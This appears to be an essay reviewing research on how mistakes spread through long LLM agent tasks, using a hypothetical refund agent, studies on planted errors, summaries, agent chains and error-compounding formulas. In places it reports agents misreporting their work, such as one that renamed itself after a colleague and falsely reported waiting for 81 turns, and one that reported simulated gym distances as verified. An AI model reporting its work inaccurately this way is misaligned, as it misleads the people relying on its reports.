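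Babu and Indukuri concede that "needless" may be too harsh a label, since an agent whose history contains two conflicting records arguably should ask. Nobody answered the agent's questions, as in their single-step tests.

The extra call adds about 0.3 seconds per action. A company could ask fewer questions by checking only before actions where a mistake would be expensive. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored 60 days ago, which is good enough for routine printed documents but worth checking before sending something valuable.

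The tripling is also less informative than it looks, because an increase was almost guaranteed. The lock held the wrong record before the agent did anything, and the agents' instructions told them not to "silently switch" to another record. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that this setup partly determined the direction of the result, and they treat its size as the finding. They used only one wording for the planted error and always placed it at the start. An agent that reads a slightly outdated record halfway through a task might behave differently.

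### What happens without a planted error

When agents found the records themselves, they drifted in 18% of the workflows they had started correctly. The share of actions on a wrong record was about 8% at the first two action steps and 28% at the third. Only some workflows had a third action, so the 8% figure comes from 288 runs and the 28% figure from 128. Among those 128 runs, the rise was steeper, from 3% to 28%. If every model ran the same tasks, these run counts amount to 36 and 16 of the 200 workflows per model.

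The rise may reflect the kind of step as well as the distance from the first binding. In the Northwind workflow, for example, the third action is emailing the owner, which requires finding a different record. However, the lock kept the rate below 9% throughout and eliminated drift. Since a lock only reminds the agent which record it chose, agents were probably losing track of that record fairly often. The scoring doesn't distinguish between agents forgetting the record and reinterpreting "it".

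Locking worked well when agents chose their own records and badly when the first record was deliberately made wrong, so its overall benefit depends on how often agents start wrong. The published figures allow a rough estimate. With a planted error, the lock added about 1.4 wrong actions per workflow. In workflows that started correctly, it prevented drift in 18%, which saves at least 0.18 wrong actions per workflow. One wrong start therefore cancels the benefit of about eight correct ones, so the lock reduces wrong actions overall only if fewer than roughly one workflow in nine starts wrong.

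The two sets of runs aren't strictly comparable, and a planted record is probably harder to recover from than an ordinary wrong guess, so the true threshold could be well above this. But in Babu and Indukuri's single-step tests, agents that had to act chose the wrong record about a quarter of the time, and a lock would be a poor choice for agents with that error rate.

### Evidence from newer models

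All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, the data are synthetic, and Babu and Indukuri chose the patterns to be difficult. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models of late 2026. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect them to do better. The researchers had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in their histories. Models that reason before answering were unaffected, but the others made more new mistakes, and larger size did not make them more resistant.

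But this resistance applies only to new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number, even if the total it started from was wrong. A model can therefore add correctly at every turn and still report a wrong total each time, much as the refund agent correctly looks up the owner of the wrong account.

More recent models do carry wrong facts forward. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) altered what tools returned to agents handling airline and retail requests. The agents ran on two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models. When the altered data put a booking's return date before its outward flight, the agents relied on that date in all 149 runs. They relied on a false payment type in 89 of 150 runs, and on a false description of an ordered item in 47 of 58. In these cases the agents had the right record with a wrong detail,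 rather than the wrong record, but the errors spread in the same way.

He and colleagues warn that such a case counts as a failure to notice evidence only if the evidence arrived before the agent first used the false fact. In another test, a tool reported that it had changed a booking when it hadn't, and agents relied on the report in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of these runs, saw it later in 27, and never saw it in 57. In 26 of the 27 runs where agents saw it too late, they stopped asserting the false claim, but by then they had already acted on it or repeated it to the customer.

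By this standard, the planted records in the binding experiment fairly test whether agents use the evidence they have. At every step, the agents had the list of candidates with their details, and the original request identified the right candidate except in the truly ambiguous workflows. This is also why re-verification worked so well in that experiment.

The closest thing to a check on current models is a retail test by Zhao and colleagues. They took a standard set of customer-service tasks and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. The agents' search tool returned only the first match and gave no sign of another. When the wrong customer came first, 13 older agents changed the wrong customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol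 in 7 of 40.

Derived errors were far more common than wrong changes. The older agents disclosed something from the other customer's profile or orders, such as an email address or order number, in 93% of conversations. Each detail was accurate for the account the agent had open. The agents completed 10% of the tasks, down from 65% when there was one such customer, probably because the orders people asked about weren't in that account.

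An agent that re-read the request and searched again would have found the same wrong customer. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in open models, and more reasoning didn't help. When the search listed both customers, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made no wrong changes, but they completed only 2 and 9 of the 40 tasks, respectively, mostly because they asked for an email address that the simulated customer didn't have.

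The successful fix was a search tool that asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. This design prevented agents from opening the wrong account, provided the customer gave the right street. Opus 5.5 completed 35 of 40 tasks, compared with 36 when only one customer had that name. Re-verification therefore needs information that distinguishes the candidate accounts, either in the original request or from the user.

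### Errors in ordinary failed runs

All of these experiments used planted errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs in which nobody had planted an error. The systems were teams of agents that answered questions or wrote software. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the wrong information and reused it. The median gap between mistake and failure was 8.5 steps when agents misread evidence and 5 when they invented facts.

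Mistakes were very hard to remove once made. In 68 runs, something contradicted the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on the contradiction in only 7. In 34 runs, they retried, changed the plan or responded in some other way, but never fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief. Wang and colleagues judge that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, the mistake was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

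This supports premise 2 for runs that fail, but it can't show how often agents correct an early mistake and succeed, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures. A language model did all the annotation, and no human checked its consistency. It placed the start of the error within one step of where human annotators had placed it in 59% of the runs with both annotations. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agent took no action on a shared or outside system, such as making a payment or sending an email, so these are failures of reasoning and search.

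Wang and colleagues also describe a case from a simulated software company in which an agent sent a message to the wrong person. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for Alex to reply. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. Each of those reports depended on the false belief that it had asked Alex.

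A wrong binding can also outlast the task if the agent stores it. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traces how errors carry from one conversation turn to later ones in models with long-term memory, either through what the model stores or through the questions that follow from its earlier answers. Stored memory usually contributed more to later errors, and correcting it worked better than correcting the questions alone. If the refund agent has saved a note that "Harbor Dental" means the Denver account, the note will still be there at the next outage, even after an apology to Boston and a second refund.

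## How a guess comes to look like a fact

An agent usually writes down one name even when it has doubts, and later steps have only that name to work from. A wrong reading would do less damage if the agent recorded its doubt too. If it wrote "Denver, or possibly Boston" next to an account, it could check again before paying anyone.

The manager's "last month" shows how this happens. She means the outage on the night of 30 November, which the log dates to December. Suppose the smaller November incident was on the 12th and affected 310 active accounts. An agent that searches for November in UTC finds only that one, and its guess then takes four forms:

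| Form | What the agent writes | What a check can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | "Last month" probably means November in UTC, so she probably means 12 November | Whether the manager thinks in UTC |
| Note | Outage: 12 November. Accounts: 310 | The log has this incident, with 310 accounts |
| Calculation | 310 × $40 = $12,400 | The multiplication is right |
| Prose | We're sorry about the outage on 12 November and have refunded you $40 | The email agrees with the note and the payment |

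The note leaves out "probably", so nothing in it suggests that the other outage could be the right one. Every later check passes, and only someone who goes back to the first row would ask which time zone the manager meant.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which an agent's hedge disappeared within one step. The agent had to create a shared folder and tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. It got an error saying that sudo could not be found, which only means that the program wasn't installed. The agent wrote, "It seems I don't have sudo privileges." One step later it wrote "I lack permissions", and a step after that it called sudo "off-limits", though it had seen only the same error message in between. It built the folder in the wrong place, and the task failed.

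### What a handoff leaves out

A handoff is the point where one step or agent passes a result to the next. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the loss of doubt at handoffs to the form these results take. A search tool, for example, accepts one start date and one end date. An agent that gives UTC a 51% chance of being the right time zone and New York time 49% sends the same search as an agent that is certain of UTC, so the next step receives no sign of the doubt. The paper calls this confidence laundering because a complete and valid request looks like a sound decision.

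A later step may still detect that the evidence is thin, but it then has to rediscover the second reading that the first step had already identified. In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues passed the earlier step's level of uncertainty to the receiving model, and this reduced overconfidence in every model they tried.

One could attach a confidence score to each result. The trouble is that "Outage: 12 November (55%)" tells a later step to be careful without telling it what else to consider. In a follow-up paper, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, therefore pass on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight, and revise the weights as evidence arrives. A simplified form of their update is

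$$w_i' \propto w_i\, e^{\rho_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the old weight of candidate $i$, $\rho_i$ is how strongly the new evidence favours it, and $w_i'$ is the new weight after rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the agent gives 12 November a weight of 0.55 and 30 November a weight of 0.45. It then finds a batch of complaints from the night of 30 November, which gives $\rho = 1.5$ for that date and 0 for the other. The weight of 30 November rises to 0.79, and the agent now favours that date. If it had carried forward only 12 November, the weight of 30 November would have been 0 and would have stayed there, because the update multiplies the existing weight.

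This method gave better answers than four other ways of tracking uncertainty in all eight combinations of two small open models and four sets of questions. On yes/no questions with Qwen3-8B, for instance, it scored 83.1% and the next best scored 78.7%. In these tests the models only answered questions and took no actions. The method also reads the model's internal states, which a company that rents a model through an online service normally can't see. Such a company could have the agent write out the alternatives in words, but the record would grow with every step.

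### Summaries and stored notes

Even when an agent writes down its doubt about a claim, that doubt can be lost the next time the note is rewritten. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with 60 claims, each written in two versions that expressed the same doubt. One version put the doubt in a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)", and the other put it in a labelled field for certainty. A model condensed each version together with identical filler notes, and a separate call to a model judged whether the result presented the claim as fact, presented it as uncertain, or omitted it.

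The models kept the doubt more often when it was in a labelled field than when it was in a bracketed aside, by about 15 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it in 30.3% of cases with the field and 14.4% with the aside, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the aside longer didn't help.

In many of the remaining cases the model had dropped the claim altogether, so nobody could mistake it for a fact. It is worse when the model keeps the claim but drops the doubt. When Haiku had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain fact and 11% of those with a field. These limits are far tighter than an ordinary memory system would set, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday rates. The benefit is also less certain for office work. Kwon first ran the test on ten claims, all from office work, and found a difference of 3.7 points that could have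 been chance. He attributes this inconclusive result to the small sample.

Agents also summarise their own work during a task. When the history grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces most of it with a summary, a step developers call compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that this summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change which claims seem settled.

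*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 of these summaries, which GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working on 90 tasks with simulated apps. For each entry, a judge model looked for a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. It found none for 3.4% of exact identifiers, 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open to-dos and 86.1% of the requests the user was supposedly still waiting on. The true shares are somewhat lower, because the judge often missed existing sources.

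These figures aren't error rates. To-dos lack a source because no tool returns a to-do list, and the entries without a source were correct about as often as the others (90.6% against 92.2%). The failed runs are more worrying. Min and Chen traced 35 of them to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 that action carried out a particular summary entry. Of these entries, 22 had no support in the tools' output, and 3 contradicted it.

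In one task, the user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to a to-do item about sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The agent could still see the user's original instruction when it did this.

Min and Chen didn't count how often successful runs also acted on unsupported entries, so we can't conclude from the 29 failures alone that such entries are especially dangerous. Their second experiment is more convincing. They deleted the entries without a source at every compaction, and the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. Without compaction, it was 78.6%. In the three other combinations of model and test, the share rose by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points.

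Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, yet each new summary contained about four of them. The summarising model was making new guesses each time, so deleting the unsupported items once would not have been enough.

This filter would not catch the refund agent's mistake. "Outage: 12 November" has a source in the incident log, but the belief that the manager meant this outage has none, and the note doesn't include that belief.

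### False figures in a chain of four agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how hard a false figure is to catch as it changes form. They built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checked that the report was consistent. Each later agent saw only the text from the one before, so the reviewer had no access to the filings.

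After the researcher's step, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar illustrate the effect with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which the researcher gives as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst then calculates an 8.3% increase that never happened, the writer attributes it to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer praises the reasoning as sound.

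They then looked for the false figures at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o read the text without sources and flagged whatever looked suspicious, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct data.

| Text | Found by GPT-4o without sources | Found by comparison with source data |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
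| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the loss came before the reviewer's step, and the largest drop came when figures turned into calculations.

In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar varied whether and when the chain was checked. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final report. Checking the final report left 58.4%, and checking at every handoff left 16.2%. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one at all.

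The comparison can't support that. The final check could find errors but not correct them, so it couldn't lower the number that survived, whereas the handoff checks passed corrections on to the next agent. The difference of 2.3 points is probably due to chance. A fair test would have let the final check send the report back. The first experiment suggests that it would have found many errors to send back, since comparison with the source data still found 67.1% of the false figures at the last stage.

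Some of the figures it missed may already have been dropped from the text. In the second experiment, which had no checks, only 65.9% of the false figures were still in the writer's text, presumably because a short report leaves things out. If the first chain dropped them at a similar rate, much of the apparent fall in detection comes from figures that had disappeared. The chains ran on different models, so this is only a guess. Deleting a figure can also leave behind a wrong growth rate, which a search for the original number would miss.

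Singh and Pawar also report that the last of the three handoff checks misses 89.3% of false figures, and they advise companies to spend their money on the first. But they appear to divide by all 346 figures, including those already gone before the last check. Only 24.6% of the 346 were still in the writer's text at that point, and the last check caught 10.7% of the 346, or over two-fifths of those that remained.

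The first check flagged 75.4% of the false figures, yet 70.2% still appeared in the analyst's text. Telling the next agent about an error evidently doesn't guarantee that it stops using the figure. The share of false figures still in the text fell most after the second check. In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the false figure disappeared but the correct one never replaced it.

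These gaps are one reason the reports with handoff checks scored lower for quality, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for reports with the final check. The scoring model had no access to the filings, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score better than an accurate one with gaps. The handoff checks did better on the measure that matters more here, with 68.6% of reports containing none of the planted errors, compared with 20.0% with the final check.

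The chains ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current models. A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of the false figures in the researcher's text, but Singh and Pawar didn't test it at the later stages. Even a very good judge has trouble spotting a plausible false amount without sources. Judges found nearly all the altered percentages, which often looked absurd, but far fewer of the altered dollar amounts.

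I would expect handoff checks to help the refund agent with some readings and not others.

A program can stop a 40-cent refund by comparing it with the $40 in the request. It can't check the date this way, because no system records the correct date for "last month". If it compared the agent's note with the incident log, it would find a real incident and approve the refund.

### When later agents correct earlier ones

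In a study of other agent chains, *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors decreased along the chain. They had two or three models in turn write and revise answers on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Between one agent and the next, 35.2% of the claims they tracked were corrected and 7.3% got worse.

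Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3, which had the worst score of the three, always went first, and that LLaMA-3-70B, which had the best, always went last in the longer chains. But some of the improvement looks real, because GPT-5.3 apparently did better when it had earlier drafts to work from. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored between 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.418 when the same model went first.

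Two differences probably explain why the studies disagree. Every agent in this study saw the original question and all the earlier answers, while Singh and Pawar's agents saw only the previous agent's text. This study's topics were also common knowledge, so a later model could recognise a mistake about photosynthesis from its training. Like this study's agents, a single refund agent can reread the manager's request and the search results until its history is compacted, but it can't tell from its training which outage she meant.

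### Contradicting evidence that agents don't use

Agents can have evidence of a mistake and still not use it. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined contained evidence against the mistake, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on evidence it had received. In 41 runs agents never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that they were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

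In 32 runs, the contradicting evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. In 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt to another agent by writing something like "please verify", but nobody checked.

Replanning rarely helped, because it responded to the lack of progress without correcting the cause. In one of the systems, a coordinating agent watched for repeated steps and drew up a new plan when it found them. But the false belief was often in the original plan or list of facts, and it carried over into the new plan. Suppose the refund agent finds that many of its 310 accounts have no payment to refund. It might search the billing records in a different way or split the accounts into smaller batches, then run into the same problem again because it never checked whether it had the right outage.

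Wang and colleagues also found that the error crossed at least two "state domains" in 85 of the 95 runs. These are parts of an agent system's working state, such as its task knowledge, the messages between agents and the connection to its tools. An error can pass from an agent's notes into a message without involving a second database, so the figure doesn't measure how often errors spread between data domains.

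*Failure as a Process* is a useful comparison because it covers 610 successful runs as well as 1,184 failed ones, and people decided the final labels. The agents used models from 2025 to do programming and system administration tasks. As in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, mistakes happened early but weren't visible until much later. The decisive error in a failed run typically came at step 7 of 27, and the first visible sign appeared about ten steps later.

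The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, an assumption about the task or the computer that the agent hadn't checked. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. It found out at step 23, when another program reported no project there.

Zhao, Li and colleagues classified how the deciding errors began, and only 4.1% came from ignoring a warning. The 88% figure from Wang and colleagues covers what happened to the evidence at any time before the run failed. Both figures can be true because an agent can start with an honest assumption and ignore the warnings later.

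A sample of failures leaves out many recoveries, since agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Warnings appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successes and 37% of the failures. Agents clearly do often use contradicting evidence. The gap may overstate how much responding helps, though, because a run is more likely to count as a success if the response worked.

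Zhao, Li and colleagues also used a separate model to monitor runs in progress and identify those already beyond recovery. It caught 18.2% of the lost runs when given only the task name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. For false premises, adding the requirements raised the share caught from 15% to 32%. A monitor for the refund task would need to be told that the manager meant the outage on the night of 30 November, which her request doesn't specify.

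## How the risk grows with steps and boundaries

A common argument against giving agents long tasks is that small risks of error multiply. If a task has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, however the others went, the chance that it gets them all right is

$$P(\text{no error}) = p^n$$

At 99% accuracy per step, this falls just below one half at 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the length $H_s$ at which the chance of a perfect run drops to $s$:

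$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. Sinha and colleagues therefore use the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step matter a lot, and pessimists use it to argue that long tasks are hopeless. Both arguments assume that every step is equally risky, that errors at different steps are unrelated, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

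### Counting readings instead of steps

The formula also needs a sensible definition of a step. If the refund agent pays and emails 310 customers, it makes 620 tool calls, and at 99% accuracy per call it would have a 0.2% chance of getting them all right. But most of these calls repeat a decision the agent has already made, such as which unit to use, and if the unit is right for the first refund, it is right for all of them.

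The number of steps is also a poor measure because failures add steps. Wang and colleagues note that retries can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. We also can't infer the number of steps from the time a person would need. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks. They found that document tasks taking people 45 to 60 minutes could need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document work.

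The risk is best measured by counting the separate readings the agent makes. The refund task has five, and if each has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.95^5$, or 22.6%. Crossing a boundary between domains adds risk because the agent has to make new readings there, while a hundred searches within one database may require no new readings.

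The 5% is only an illustration, and real rates vary a great deal between kinds of reading, as Babu and Indukuri's tests showed for records. Suppose that "active" is wrong 20% of the time and the other four readings 1% each. The chance of at least one error is then 23.2%, but it drops to 3.9% if the agent asks the manager what "active" means and gets a clear answer. One question can therefore remove most of the risk if it's about the reading most likely to be wrong. When all five readings each have a 5% chance of being wrong, settling one only reduces the chance of at least one error from 22.6% to 18.5%.

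The agent does have to make some readings separately for each customer. For example, it chooses a contact for each account, and if it picks the wrong one 1% of the time, it has a 96% chance of sending at least one of 310 emails to the wrong person. But the expected number of wrong emails is only about three. For readings like this, the expected number of errors is more informative than the chance of having any.

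### When errors occur together

Errors in different readings are unlikely to be fully independent. An agent that doesn't look up the payment service's unit may also not look up its time zone, so the two errors will tend to occur in the same runs. If the error rate of each reading stays the same, this positive correlation makes an error-free run more likely than it would be with independent errors.

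To see why, take two readings that are each wrong in 10 of 100 runs. If the errors are independent, they coincide in one run on average, so 19 runs contain an error and 81 don't. If they coincide in two runs, only 18 contain an error. In general, for two readings with the same accuracy,

$$P(\text{both right}) = p^2 + \text{Cov}$$

where the covariance, $\text{Cov}$, measures how far the two outcomes move together. Here $p$ is 0.9, and a covariance of 0.01 raises the result from 0.81 to 0.82. With more than two readings, the same thing happens when they share a cause, such as a badly documented system that makes all of them harder.

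The following table gives the chance of at least one error when each reading is wrong 5% of the time.

| Readings | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

For five readings, the chance of an error if errors are independent is close to the worst case. Someone who assumes independence may greatly overestimate that chance but can underestimate it by at most 2.4 percentage points.

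Khanal and colleagues argue the opposite, that success falls faster than $p^n$ as tasks get longer because errors are positively correlated. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. They treat long tasks as four times as long, so the predicted success rate on long tasks is $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, but the model completed only 22.2% of them.

Either the individual steps were harder in the long tasks or there were more than four times as many of them. Correlation can't explain this shortfall, because at fixed error rates it would push success above 33.0%. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the short tasks take people up to 5 minutes and the long ones take 30 to 120, at least six times as long. Six times as many steps would give a predicted success rate of 19.0%, slightly below what the model achieved.

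The pattern also doesn't hold for most of their models. On long tasks, eight of the ten did better than the same factor of four predicts. One of the eight is Mistral Nemo, their other example, which did much worse than predicted on medium tasks (12.1% against a predicted 28.6%) but better on long ones (12.1% against a predicted 8.2%).

The intuition that correlation is dangerous probably comes from backup checks, where it really is. A task with five readings needs all of them to be right, while a mistake with two checks behind it gets through only if both checks miss it. Wang and colleagues write the chance of this as

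$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are misses by the first and second checks. If each misses 20% of errors independently, 4% get past both. If the second check misses 80% of what the first one missed, because both read the same misleading note, 16% get through. A company that adds a second reviewer needs to know how that reviewer does on the first one's misses, and the reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't provide this.

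### Errors that lead to more errors

Khanal and colleagues' explanation rests on the idea that "a confused agent tends to stay confused". This may well be true, but it concerns what happens after the first error. Wang and colleagues give a general formula for the chance of avoiding failure, which works equally well for avoiding a first error:

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ steps}) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

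Here $h_t$ is the chance of an error at step $t$ when every earlier step was right. The risk can change from step to step, and the steps don't have to be independent. But the formula doesn't depend on how the agent behaves after an error, so confusion that begins with an error can't reduce the chance of an error-free run.

An error that makes later errors more likely increases the damage. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of error at each of two steps, except that an error at the first raises the chance at the second to 50%. The chance of no error is still 81%, but the average number of errors per 100 runs rises from 20 to 24. In the earlier example, both readings kept an overall error rate of 10%, whereas here the second step's overall rate rises to 14%.

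Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment shows both kinds of change. Each turn required only one lookup and one addition, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so the model's accuracy per turn must have fallen during the run.

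A model's accuracy could fall during a long task because the history is long or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers. With every earlier answer corrected, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Planted mistakes made even these large models less accurate, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Self-conditioning starts only after an error, so only the effect of a long history lowers the chance of completing the whole task without one.

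Models that reason before answering may have avoided the effect because they ignored their earlier answers and worked on each new turn separately. Deleting old turns helped the other models. This is easy in a running-total task, where the model needs only the latest total, but the refund agent would lose the evidence for checking which outage the manager meant. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well, because the rechecking filled up the space available for the history and led some models to make new arithmetic mistakes.

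There is also some evidence of self-conditioning in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, although they admit that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective. Wang and colleagues cite the programming agent SWE-agent. When it used GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap is probably due to difficulty, since a file that causes one failed edit is likely to cause another.

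### Recovery

An agent that makes a mistake may still correct it before it does any harm. Wang and colleagues represent this with a simple model in which a run is always in one of three states:

- **Clean:** nothing is wrong. At each step, the run has a chance $q$ of becoming contaminated.
- **Contaminated:** the agent is working with an error. At each step, it has a chance $r$ of recovering and a chance $b$ of failing irreversibly.
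- **Failed:** the run can't recover.

With their illustrative values of 3% for $q$ and 5% for $b$, and an assumed recovery rate of 25%, 97% of runs are clean after one step and 3% are contaminated. In the second step, 25% of the contaminated runs recover, 5% of them fail, and 3% of the clean runs become contaminated. This leaves 94.84% clean, 5.01% contaminated and 0.15% failed.

After 100 steps, about 64% of runs have avoided failure, compared with 11% if the agent never recovers. The error rate is the same in both cases, and the chance of a run with no errors at all, $p^n$, is 4.8%. Recovery makes such a large difference because a contaminated run can be corrected before it fails. With these values, a contaminated run fails before it is corrected with probability $b/(b+r)$, or one time in six, whereas without recovery it always fails eventually.

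The values are invented, and nobody has measured them for office agents.

The model also needs a change to fit the refund task. A constant $b$ means that a mistake is equally likely to become irreversible at any step. In the refund task, a mistake can't become irreversible while the agent is only searching, but it does at the first wrong payment. The risk from a mistake therefore depends on how many chances the agent has to correct it before that payment. If the agent had a 25% chance of recovery at each step, early mistakes would be less dangerous, because an error made five steps before the payment would survive 24% of the time, compared with 75% for an error made one step before.

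This depends on the agent finding evidence of its mistake. If no record shows what the manager meant by "active", the agent has no chance of recovering at any step, even if it runs fifty more searches.

### One reading applied to many customers

The formulas so far give every error the same weight, but a single misreading can affect hundreds of people. Suppose the agent uses the wrong meaning of "active" and adds 300 customers to the refund list. At $40 each, the extra refunds cost $12,000. If the agent makes this mistake in 5% of tasks, the average cost is $600 per task.

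Now suppose the agent decides separately for each of those 300 customers and wrongly pays 5% of them. The average cost is again $600, from 15 wrong refunds, but the cost would usually be close to that average and would exceed $1,000 in fewer than 1% of tasks. With the shared reading, 19 tasks in 20 cost nothing and the other one costs $12,000.

The shared error is much harder to discover by testing the agent. A company that ran the agent on ten such tasks would have a 60% chance of seeing no error, whereas separate errors would almost certainly appear in the first task. Once a shared error has happened, it should be easier to spot. If half of the people on a list don't belong there, someone who checks five names at random will probably find at least one of them. But that person has to know what the manager meant by "active", or every name will look fine.

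*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a shared error affects teams of agents that answer questions, using three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team, such as a chain, a vote and a debate. When all the agents received material containing a mistake, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, probably because the others still had the correct version. By the same logic, six agents that all work from the same wrong customer list offer little protection against the error.

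Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread by measuring each agent separately. Their method, called REPA, has four steps:

1. Run the same question with and without a planted error.
2. Have a judge model score how much each agent's input and output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four kinds of error.
3. From many such pairs, estimate how strongly each agent's input responds to the messages it receives, and how strongly its output responds to its input.
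4. Combine these estimates along the paths that messages take through the team.

For one agent, the prediction is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{out}} = M A f$$

where $f$ holds the changes in the messages it receives, $A$ converts them into a change in its input, and $M$ converts that into a change in its output. With only one kind of error and three agents in a chain that pass on 90%, 50% and 80% of a change, the final answer would change by 36% of the original amount. If an error can reach the final agent by several paths, the method adds up their contributions.

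The predictions ranked the test conditions well. Their rank correlation with the measured changes averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that related the planted error directly to the final answer. They were less accurate about the size of a change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. The method can therefore help a company find where in a system a mistake would spread most, but its scores aren't probabilities of failure.

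A similar test for the refund agent would plant the wrong meaning of "active" and measure how much the customer list, the payments and the emails change. This would show how far the mistake spreads. To measure how often the agent makes the mistake, the company would need runs without a planted error.

### The half-life debate

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of mostly technical tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

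Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a very simple rule fits these data. For each minute that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, which means that success decays like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, and $T_{50}$ is the agent's time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is $p^n$ with each minute as a step. It also predicts that an agent can do a task with 99% reliability only if the task is no longer than about 1/70 of its time horizon.

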